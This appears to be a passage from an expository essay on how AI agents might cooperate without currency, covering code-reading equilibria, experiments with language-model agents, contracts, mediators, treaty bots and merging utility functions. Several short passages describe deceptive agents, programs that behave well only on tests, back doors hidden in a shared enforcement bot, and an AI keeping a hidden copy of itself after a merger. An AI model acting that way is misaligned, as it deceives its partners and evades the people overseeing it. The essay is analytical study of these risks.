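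Reading each other's code doesn't settle how A and B divide the gains. They could use matching programs that give each of them a payoff of 2, or matching programs that give A 0.5 and B 2.5. Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) let players hand their decision to a "commitment device", which might be a program, a lawyer or a published promise to match a competitor's price. Each device responds to the device the other player has chosen. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, they prove that a single collection of devices can support every achievable outcome that gives both players at least their threat points. The game need only be played once, and each player is free to play without a device. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs also covers outcomes that require a joint lottery. In one of their games, only one of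 two rivals can win a prize worth 10. If the rivals are to do equally well, Tennenholtz's equilibria give each at most 3.125 on average, while a joint lottery gives each 5.

Having so many equilibria can be an obstacle. If A's owner submits the copy program for the equal split and B's owner submits the one for the lopsided split, the texts don't match and both get 0. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to manage this if they can talk first. But buyer and seller still prefer different contracts and have to bargain over which to sign, which is especially difficult when each has private information. Strangers who trade at a going market price have less to settle. Mutual withholding also remains an equilibrium, since neither side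 gains by switching programs if the other will withhold regardless.

### Knowing only part of the code

In practice, agents will often have only partial information about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this information doesn't help if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other side sees. The only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are then those of the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. The paper gives the example of a player who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test cases. The program can pass every test and still defect in a real case that it can tell apart from the tests.

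To study incomplete but informative knowledge, they let each player choose from eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, DUPOC, CUPOD and four others that react to their opponent in different ways. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 0 and −1.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2. In another, they both cooperate with probability 11/18 and get 1.5 on average. In the last, both always defect and get 0. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

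Under partial transparency, each program receives a list giving the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, instead of the opponent's code. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this list removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Each program also has a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with at a transparency of 1.

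At a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. When transparency was 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for information about how programs behave and 0.07 for information about how similar their code is. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency, because a program that cautious will defect if there is any chance that its opponent is the wrong kind.

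The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and real agents would not have a complete list of the programs they might face. The sharpness of the jump depends on what is assumed about two pairings in the library, whose outcomes involve the same kind of open question about proof length that affects PrudentBot. One assumption gives a single sharp threshold, while under the other, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but less abruptly. In both cases, agents that can tolerate some risk do not need to know everything about each other. That makes code reading more practical than the theory of FairBot suggests, but it also means that an agent will sometimes cooperate with a partner that cheats.

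### Language models as readers and writers of code

Before language models, programs that tried to analyse each other did badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested them on 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments and the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Models made more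 mistakes with strategies that involve chance. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best ones can do now.

An error rate of 12 per cent would not by itself ruin the deal between A and B. Suppose each system delivers if it judges that the other is a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is wrong 12 per cent of the time. Two conditional cooperators would each deliver 88 per cent of the time and get 1.76 on average. A system that always withholds would be mistaken for a conditional cooperator 12 per cent of the time and get 0.36 on average. Cooperating would yield more than always withholding as long as the error rate stayed below 40 per cent.

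But that calculation assumes a cheat is no harder to recognise than an honest partner. The strategies in the test came from a public research library, so the models may have seen some of them, or discussions of them, in training. Nobody had written them to fool a language model. A system that wanted to cheat could try many versions of its code and submit one that the other side's model misreads.

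Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. They used agents based on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave each agent one of three goals. Some had to maximise their own payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest could use deception where it helped. Each match had ten stages. In every stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. The programs could read each other while they ran, and each agent could study the code its opponent had used in the last stage before writing its next program.

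The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets one point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one. All three types of agent generally did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it somewhat, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

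Programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still paid attention to their opponents, since only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But they increasingly adapted between stages and wrote programs that responded to past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

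This suggests that when agents meet repeatedly, their past moves may be a simpler basis for cooperation than their code. If so, code matters most in one-off deals and first meetings, where there are no past moves to consider. The experiment did not test such cases, because every program played ten rounds against the same opponent.

The researchers then calculated which type of agent would spread if success made it more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Being able to read each other's code therefore did not guarantee cooperation.

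Glass used newer models and replaced code with plain language. In the game, the first player has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the second or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies, each of which played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

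The winner shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. The strategy that always keeps everything came last, because only the strategy of always sharing, which came second to last, shared with it. As in the economy with wine, only one player at a time has anything to give, so the result is some evidence that readable strategies can replace coins.

The test's conditions favor cooperation, however. With a sum of 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, because in the game extra money matters less the more a player has. Players also cannot lie about their strategies, since the language model applies each strategy as written in the document. In real dealings, an agent could publish a generous strategy and follow a different one.

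### From short programs to neural networks

DUPOC is only a few lines of code. A modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict from them how the system will act in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues name the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory. Even for toy programs, their computer-checked framework is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it.

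Neural networks often behave randomly, but proof-based cooperation can allow for that. Critch and colleagues analyse a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least a certain probability and, if it finds one, cooperates with that probability itself. If the probability is 95 per cent, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. The main difficulty is that we lack a way to find such proofs for neural networks.

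One response is to settle for judgement instead of proof. Glass points out that knowledge of an organisation's, a person's or an AI's strategy usually comes from an investigation that ends in a summary. A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is phrased, whereas a program that relies on proofs will miss cooperation it cannot prove. But the language model can also misread a strategy. In Glass's game, losing a share because others misread your strategy is about five times as bad as giving one by mistake, so players have a strong reason to make their strategies easy to understand.

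Another response is to keep the neural network out of the final decision. A's model could write a short program, as the Kimi agents did, and have that program determine whether the computing time is released. B could then verify a few lines of code instead of a neural network, but would also need to know that the program controls the data centre and that A's model cannot replace or override it once B has delivered.

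## Binding agreements, and whether they still need payments

If B can't tell whether A's program really controls the data centre, the two could rely on something outside themselves to hold them to a deal. They could sign a contract that attaches payments to their actions, hand the decision to a third party, or build an AI together to enforce the terms. Any of these can make a promise reliable, but a party that would lose by accepting the deal still has no reason to accept it.

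Suppose A wants to run a project in B's laboratory. A values the project at 10 tokens, but it would disrupt B's work, and B would need 2 tokens to make up for that. B is free to refuse, in which case both get 0. If B agrees, A gets 10 and B gets −2.

A could bind itself to keep to the plan and leave on time. Even if B fully believed this commitment, it would refuse, because the plan leaves it 2 tokens worse off. If A also pays B 6 tokens, each gains 4. Any payment between 2 and 10 tokens would leave both better off, and 6 splits the gain equally.

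Commitment and payment solve different problems. Without a payment, doing nothing is Pareto-efficient, because the only alternative makes B worse off. The payment creates an outcome that both prefer to doing nothing. Commitment makes that outcome safe to agree to, since otherwise B could take the tokens and refuse, or A could run the project and not pay. The swap of computing for laboratory time needs only commitment, because both systems gain from it without a payment.

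### Payment contracts

A payment contract lists what each party will pay or receive, depending on what everyone does. It needs an enforcer, such as a court or a program that holds deposits from both sides, and the enforcer must be able to observe what the parties did.

In the swap, a system that withholds while the other delivers gets 3, and the other gets −1. Suppose a contract makes a system that withholds pay the other 2. If its partner delivers, a system now gets 2 for delivering and 1 for withholding. If its partner withholds, it gets 1 for delivering, which is −1 plus the fine of 2, and 0 for withholding. Each system therefore does better to deliver whatever the other does, so both deliver and neither pays the fine.

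A contract like this works as a threat, so the parties need something to lose, but no money has to change hands. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes earlier work in which an outsider steers the players of a game by promising payments that are owed only if certain outcomes occur, and those outcomes never do. The laboratory project is different because A has to give B something worth more than 2 every time.

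### Promises that each side makes alone

How the parties arrive at a contract also matters. In the games that Jackson and Wilkie analysed, each player makes promises without needing the others' agreement.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that differs from the swap only in that a player who withholds while the other delivers gets 4 instead of 3. An easy solution seems to be for each player to promise to pay the other 2 for delivering. Neither would then gain by withholding, and the two payments would cancel out.

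But if B makes that promise, A can do better with a different one. Suppose A promises B 1.1 for every delivery that either of them makes, including A's own. With both promises in force, the payoffs are:

| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | A 1.8, B 2.2 | A −0.1, B 3.1 |
| A withholds | A 2.9, B 0.1 | A 0, B 0 |

A has made its own delivery unattractive, so it will withhold no matter what B does. B's best reply is to deliver for a gain of 0.1. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. B could use the same trick against A. Jackson and Wilkie found that every equilibrium of this game is inefficient.

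This failure depends on the payoffs. A player can always withhold and pay the other to deliver. In the example above, that yields almost 3, which is more than the 2 from cooperating. With the payoffs of the original swap, it would yield slightly less than 2, so a player would have no reason to try it. Jackson and Wilkie also analysed a game with the original swap's payoffs, each raised by 1, and found that promises can support cooperation there. Unilateral promises therefore can secure cooperation in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in others. Letting the players make their offers in turn does not help, as long as each can still respond to the other.

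### Contracts that everyone has to accept

Jackson and Wilkie concluded that players in such games need to make contracts jointly and rule out later side promises that would undo them. Players can also protect a contract by removing the reason for side promises. If A and B agree to split the total equally whatever happens, each gets 2 when both deliver, 1.5 when one does and 0 when neither does, so both want both to deliver.

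Geffner and colleagues worked out two procedures for reaching a joint contract. In one of their examples, which resembles the laboratory project, two players can each follow an old plan or a new one. They get 0 each if both follow the old plan, and −2 each if their choices differ. If both follow the new plan, one player gets 10 and the other gets −3.

If only unilateral promises are possible, the player who would gain 10 has no reason to offer more than it takes to stop the other player from backing out of the new plan. Backing out would leave the other player with −2, so a payment of 1 is enough. The other player then ends up with −2, worse off than if the new plan had never come up.

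In one procedure, the players vote after making their promises, and a single vote against cancels every promise. The player who gains can then promise 6, which leaves the two players with 4 and 3, and both will accept. Geffner and colleagues consider this procedure unrealistic in most settings because it lets players cancel promises that are supposed to be binding.

Their other procedure builds up the payment in small steps. No player can promise more than 1 per round, and the promises continue only if everyone agrees to another round. After six rounds the payment has reached 6. If anyone departs from the schedule, the promises stop and both players go back to the old plan. This is safe because an extra promise of 1 is too small to outweigh the loss of 2 from following different plans.

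This works in almost any game with finitely many moves if the steps are small enough. The players can reach any outcome that has the highest possible total payoff and is better for each of them than some equilibrium of the original game. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament talks, in which countries give up weapons a few at a time. The procedure doesn't settle how to divide the gain, and they suggest a default, such as an equal split, for players who can't agree.

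A third party can also help, even if it only holds deposits. With only two parties, A can cancel the effect of a fine B would owe A by promising to refund it. If B would owe a fine to a third party as well, A would have to refund both fines while receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie proved that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game.

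Baliga and Sjöström point out another advantage of fines paid to an outsider, which is that renegotiation is not a problem because a fine only moves value from one person to another. If a punishment would instead destroy something valuable, both parties may want to call it off when the time comes. However, a fine deters only a party that can pay it. An agent with few assets may be unable to post a large enough deposit, however sincere its promise.

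### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and lets agents hand their decisions over to it. For the swap, the plan could be to deliver for both systems if both delegate to the mediator, and to withhold for the delegating system if only one does.

If A and B both delegate, they get 2 each. If only A delegates and B acts for itself, the mediator withholds A's computing, and B gets at most 0. Even without payments or fines, delegating is never worse for either system than acting alone, and it is better when the other delegates too. The result is the same as when two programs read each other's code, but A and B need to understand only the mediator's plan, which can be very short.

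The mediator enforces the agreement by controlling what the parties do, so A has to give it control over the data centre. If A keeps a way to override the mediator, B has no protection. The plan can also be badly designed. If the mediator delivered for A even when only A had delegated, B could act for itself, withhold and collect 3. Finally, both parties have to be able to verify that the mediator will follow its published plan.

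In *CoopEval*, a study of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that mediators and payment contracts can both reach any outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. The same is true of repeated play and of reputation based on a full history, if another round is likely enough. In the laboratory project, however, B prefers to do nothing, so B would never consent to a mediator whose plan was to go ahead. Contracts can do more because they can change the payoffs. In an example from the paper, one player can give up 1 so that another gains 10. If the second pays the first 5, each ends up with 5, which was impossible without the payment.

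### Treaty bots

A treaty bot, as Guive Assadi describes it, is a hypothetical AI that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. They would have to settle the terms, build the system and give it enough power over their assets to act on a breach. A bot for A and B might control access to both the data centre and the laboratory, and release each week of computing only after B had done its share of the work. Unlike a jointly built successor that takes over everything, it would leave A and B with their own goals and property.

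A simple mediator follows a fixed plan, whereas a treaty bot could supervise an agreement for years and judge cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the laboratory delivers late because of a power cut. A short program can check the date, but deciding whether the power cut excuses the delay takes judgement. A bot with that kind of judgement would probably be a neural network, which the parties would again have difficulty checking. The more an agreement leaves to the bot's judgement, the harder it is to verify in advance what the bot will do.

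Assadi mentions that a treaty bot could fail if one party secretly built a flaw or a back door into it, so that the bot would hold everyone else to the agreement but not that party. Building the bot together is supposed to prevent this, but it also gives every party access to the design, and a dishonest party succeeds if the others miss even one hidden flaw.

A less sophisticated party may also be unable to help design the bot or inspect it properly. A small laboratory dealing with a much more capable AI company could hire an expert, but it would have to trust the expert and have some way to pay them. Giving the bot control over only a limited deposit would cap the laboratory's losses, but it would also limit the agreements the bot could enforce.

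A treaty bot could enforce a payment of 6 tokens as easily as a delivery date. But like any other enforcer, it would not give B a reason to accept the project without a payment.

### Contracts and mediators among language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these devices in experiments with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points.

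The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In all four games, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but self-interested players who meet only once have reason not to cooperate.

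The researchers added one device at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again after each round with a probability of 80 per cent, and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** every player proposed a mediator, all of them voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
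- **Contracts:** every player proposed a payment for each possible action, and all of them voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

Every combination of models played each game three times, except with reputation, where partners kept changing. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everyone does.

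| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

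Contracts and mediation worked best overall. Contracts did better than mediation mostly because of the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the trust game, plain repetition worked better than either. Good contracts were also hardest to design in that game, where most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

Reputation did badly, and did worse when the models saw a fuller history. Of these devices, the fuller history is the closest to the public record that can replace money in Kocherlakota's theorem, but the theorem assumes a complete record, and these models saw only the last few rounds. They also used that history poorly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

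Much of the difference between contracts and mediation came from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common, the average score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, with mediation and with contracts. So among capable agents, a mechanism without payments may work as well as one with them, at least in games like these.

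Payments also carry a risk, because a contract can move points from one player to another. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and the researchers thought Claude was sometimes too nice. With mediators, which only choose actions, Claude averaged 1.33.

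The study's payments are transfers of utility, so it does not show that AI agents need money. The software subtracts points from one player's score and adds them to another's, and points are the players' only objective. Players don't have to earn points before paying them, can't run out, and don't have to find someone else who will accept the points they receive. The software also enforces every contract perfectly. If all players cooperate in the symmetric games, the payments cancel out, so they work mainly as threats.

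None of the four games resembles the laboratory project, where one party loses unless the other compensates it. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that transferring utility is often impossible in practice, because an item may be worth much less to the recipient than to the giver. Currency helps because the recipient can exchange it for whatever they value most.

### Replacing the payment

Now suppose that A and B have no currency but can still make binding agreements. The project is still worth 10 to A and −2 to B. A could compensate B in several other ways.

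A could promise B a favour, such as some computing next month. This works as well as a payment if A loses 6 by doing the favour and B gains 6 from it, and even better if B gains more than A loses. But if A's only possible favour means A loses 9 and B gains 3, each ends up only 1 ahead, and 6 of the 8 units of gain are lost. If B has no use for anything A can do, they can't make a deal.

A favour also requires the parties to describe the service in advance, judge what it will be worth later and verify that A has provided it. The promise would be more useful if B could pass it on to someone else. But if people accepted it only because others would accept it later, it would be working as money.

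**A lottery** can replace the payment if there is another outcome that B wants. Suppose B has a project of its own that would give B 10 and A −2, and the laboratory has room for only one of the two projects. If they toss a coin to choose, each expects half of 10 plus half of −2, which is 4, the same as each got with the payment of 6. Tossing a coin to decide whether the first project goes ahead at all wouldn't help, because B would still lose 1 on average.

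A and B both gain on average as long as A's project has between a one-in-six and a five-in-six chance of winning. Within that range, they can change the odds to divide the gain differently, as they could by changing a price. They don't need a common scale to see whether they gain, because each only has to compare its own average with 0.

Lotteries can also help when a favour is too big and can't be divided. Suppose A can offer only one favour, which would make A lose 15 and B gain 15. If A promises a 40 per cent chance of it, A's expected loss is 6, and both parties again expect a net gain of 4.

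If A loses the draw, it then has to provide a favour worth 15 for a project worth 10, so it has a strong reason to back out. The agreement therefore has to bind the loser, and the draw has to be one that neither side can influence. A payment of 6 would instead give both sides a certain gain of 4.

Suppose again that B wants C's rare metals and C wants A's computing. A loses 3 by providing the computing, and C gains 6 from it. C loses 3 by providing the metals, and B gains 6 from them. All three could sign a contract under which A provides the computing to C, C provides the metals to B, and B allows the project. The net gains would be 7 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C.

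This contract gives everyone a gain without any currency, but all three have to sign it. C can hold out for a larger share, because the deal fails without C. And if C's metals are faulty, B loses its compensation for a project that only A wanted. With currency, A and B could close their deal before B had decided where to buy its metals.

Longer chains may be necessary if no single agent can link A to B. The number of possible chains grows very quickly:

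| Other agents | One go-between | Two go-betweens | Three go-betweens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 |

AI systems could find a working chain, if there was one, without checking every possible chain. If 1,000 agents published what they could offer and what they wanted, there would be at most about a million links between them. A standard search would go through those links once, which would take a computer well under a second.

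Finding the best set of chains is harder, because many chains will compete for the same services and the amounts have to be right at every step. The agents also have to honestly report what they want, even though an agent that admits how much it would gain invites the others to ask for more. Then every agent in the chain has to sign. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting, a contract between three agents succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one between ten agents only 35 per cent.

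If A and B expected many projects, they could avoid much of this with a standing agreement to carry out every project whose total gain is greater than its total loss. If half of the projects gave A 10 and B −2, and the other half did the reverse, each system would gain 4 per project on average, without tokens, go-betweens or a new negotiation each time. But they would have to agree on a common scale for A's gains and B's losses, and find a way to stop each other from exaggerating. B would also have to keep consenting if most of the projects turned out to favour A.

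## Merging utility functions into one agent

Merging would build that standing agreement into the goal of a single agent. The agent would carry out every project whose weighted gain exceeded its weighted loss. A and B would no longer exist as separate parties, so neither could exaggerate its losses or withdraw consent.

### From two agents to one

The merger that Dai proposed in 2008 comes down to four steps:

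1. A and B agree on weights, the numbers that fix how much each party's utility counts in the new agent's goal.
2. They design a successor that maximises the weighted sum of their utility functions.
3. They build it together, and both check during construction that it will pursue the agreed goal.
4. They hand over everything they own and know, and shut down.

In the original swap, a week of laboratory time yields three proteins or one alloy, and a week of computing yields three alloys or one protein. A successor that owns both resources compares these yields using the weights the founders chose. The table shows the result for each founder's goal, compared with no cooperation.

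| A's share of the weight | What the successor does | Proteins | Alloys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Uses both resources for alloys | −1 | +3 |
| 25% to 75% | Uses the laboratory for proteins and the computing for alloys | +2 | +2 |
| Above 75% | Uses both resources for proteins | +3 | −1 |

All three outcomes are Pareto-efficient, but B would refuse a merger that gave A more than 75 per cent of the weight, because B would do better alone. If A's weight is between 25 and 75 per cent, the exact figure makes no difference to this decision, though it could affect other decisions.

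During the handover, A could give up the data centre while B keeps the laboratory. Dai later suggested a way to prevent this danger. If only one founder transfers its assets, the successor uses them exactly as that founder would have. It pursues the joint goal only once it has both founders' assets. A then loses nothing by transferring its assets, even if B backs out. But a founder could still hold something back. For example, A might hand over the data centre and keep a hidden copy of itself running elsewhere, since software is easy to copy.

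Two good reasons support Dai's view that a new system is easier to check than a running one. A jointly built machine starts out empty, so both founders can inspect the hardware, load the agreed program and watch it start. They can also choose a design that is easy to inspect, whereas A's developers designed it for whatever they needed at the time.

This argument supports the claim that the code is genuine better than the claim that anyone understands it. If the successor is a neural network, the founders can be certain of its training data and training method and still not know what goal it has learned. Dai's comparison holds best for a successor whose goal is written in a form both founders can read.

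The agents could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the joint goal and keep their own hardware, which could be useful if they were far apart. But each would then have to verify a running system, so this version needs Dai's trusted third party. Without one, an agent could gain by only pretending to adopt the joint goal, just as it gains by withholding in the swap.

### Why a weighted sum

The successor could in principle combine the two utility functions in some other way, for instance by multiplying them. The usual argument for adding them comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

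- Each party ranks risky options by their expected (average) utility.
- The merged agent also ranks risky options by expected utility.
- If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the merged agent.

It follows that the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that affects no decision. For two parties:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + constant

If the merged agent also ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every party does, it can use weights that are zero or positive.

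*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. The main argument starts from the third premise, by which two options that are equally good for A and equally good for B must be equally good for the merged agent. The merged agent's utility can therefore depend only on A's utility and B's utility. For a coin toss between two options, A, B and the merged agent each assign a utility equal to the average of their utilities for the two options. The rule that turns A's and B's utilities into the merged agent's utility must therefore turn averages into averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

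A successor whose utility function is the product of its founders' utility functions can prefer an outcome that both founders consider worse. Suppose A and B can toss a coin to decide who gets a utility of 4 while the other gets 0. Each expects 2, so both prefer the toss to getting 1 for certain. The successor prefers the certain outcome, because the product is then 1, while the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands.

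A real successor would probably not match the agreed goal exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, showed that small departures have limited effects. Suppose that when both founders think one option is at least as good as another, the merged agent sometimes ranks it lower, but never by more than 0.2 on its own utility scale. Its utility function is then always within 0.1 of some weighted sum of theirs. The result requires every error to be small, so it does not cover a successor that occasionally makes a very large one.

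*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem also implies that the weights stay the same in every situation. This causes difficulties if the parties differ in patience. Suppose a benefit loses 10 per cent of its value to A for every week of delay, and 50 per cent of its value to B. If the weights are equal at the start, a benefit five weeks after the merger counts for 0.59 of its full value if it goes to A and 0.03 if it goes to B, so the original plan favours A by about 19 to 1 at that point. If the successor went back to equal weights each week, it would keep abandoning its own plans. To stay consistent, it has to keep track of how much time has passed since the merger. Its rewards are therefore non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on history as well as on the present state.

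### What the theorem leaves open

The parties have to bargain over the weights because Harsanyi's theorem does not determine them, and what each could get without a deal will affect the result. The theorem is compatible with giving A 99 per cent of the weight, and it doesn't show that either party has a reason to merge.

A weight also means nothing until the founders fix the scale of each utility function. Suppose B's function gives ten points per alloy instead of one. B makes the same choices as before, because multiplying all its utilities by ten does not change which option scores highest. But in a merger with nominally equal weights, one alloy now counts as much as ten proteins. A's effective share of the weight is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, and the successor uses both resources for alloys.

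Mongin (1994) discusses a related objection by the economist Amartya Sen, who wanted the parties' utilities to be defined independently of the weighted sum, and the weights to stay the same when the utilities changed. The objection was part of a long dispute about whether Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi against the charge that utilities derived from choices between gambles need not measure well-being. AIs negotiating a merger do not have to settle that dispute, since they need only terms that both accept. But they can't determine fair terms from their utility functions alone.

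Sometimes the weights alone cannot produce an acceptable merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each.

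Suppose a merged agent would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and an 80 per cent chance of reaching the staple goal. If it gives the two goals equal weight, it always chooses paperclips, so the staple AI gets nothing and refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the goals, which would give the paperclip AI a 45 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 40 per cent chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never value a coin toss more highly than both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged agent was not rational by the standard definition.

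The founders can avoid this problem by tossing the coin before the successor starts work and giving it only the winning goal. They could also set the weights at about 47 per cent for paperclips and 53 per cent for staples, which makes the two goals equally attractive to the successor. It would then be willing to toss a coin, but equally willing not to. If the chance of making enough staples later rose to 81 per cent, it would have a reason to drop paperclips. The founders therefore need to specify the coin toss as well as the weights, and make the result of the toss permanent.

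Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this as an open problem for jointly owned machines. Several plans can tie for the highest weighted sum, and some of them may be worse for one party than walking away. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to remove these ties, so that each set of weights leads to one division of the gains. Dai also came to think that cooperative game theory, the study of groups that can make binding agreements, described mergers better than simple averaging, because its solutions have to give every party enough reason to join.

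### When the founders hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events, but two AIs with different training data may assign different ones. Dai originally proposed averaging their beliefs along with their utilities, but the September message gives an example in which this fails too.

Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which each AI values at 2 units of utility, and each values the contents at 3. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each would spend the dollar, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own combination. A merged agent with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from an attempt, so it would leave the safe closed. Both AIs would foresee this and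 refuse to merge.

Critch found a way of merging that avoids the problem, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result in a shorter form. It proves that a merged agent's plan is Pareto-efficient, by the expectations of its founders A and B, only if the agent follows two rules. The agent must use A's beliefs to judge how well an action serves A, and B's beliefs to judge how well it serves B. It must also shift weight over time towards the founder whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has observed.

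To apply the second rule, the agent multiplies each founder's starting weight by the probability that the founder gave to the observations. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 while B thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, the calculation is:

A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

B: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The weights are now 4 to 1, or 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. If it stays dry, they are 1 to 4 instead.

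Suppose the agent allocates a block of computing time after seeing the weather. Each founder's goal gains 30 from the whole block, 20 from half of it and 0 from none. The table shows the weighted sum for each choice.

| | All for A | Half each | All for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| After rain (80% A, 20% B) | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| After a dry day (20% A, 80% B) | 6 | 20 | 24 |

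With fixed equal weights, the agent always splits the block, and each founder gets 20. With shifting weights, A gets the whole block after rain and B gets it after a dry day. Before the weather is known, A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 30, so it expects 24. B also expects 24, so both prefer the shifting weights.

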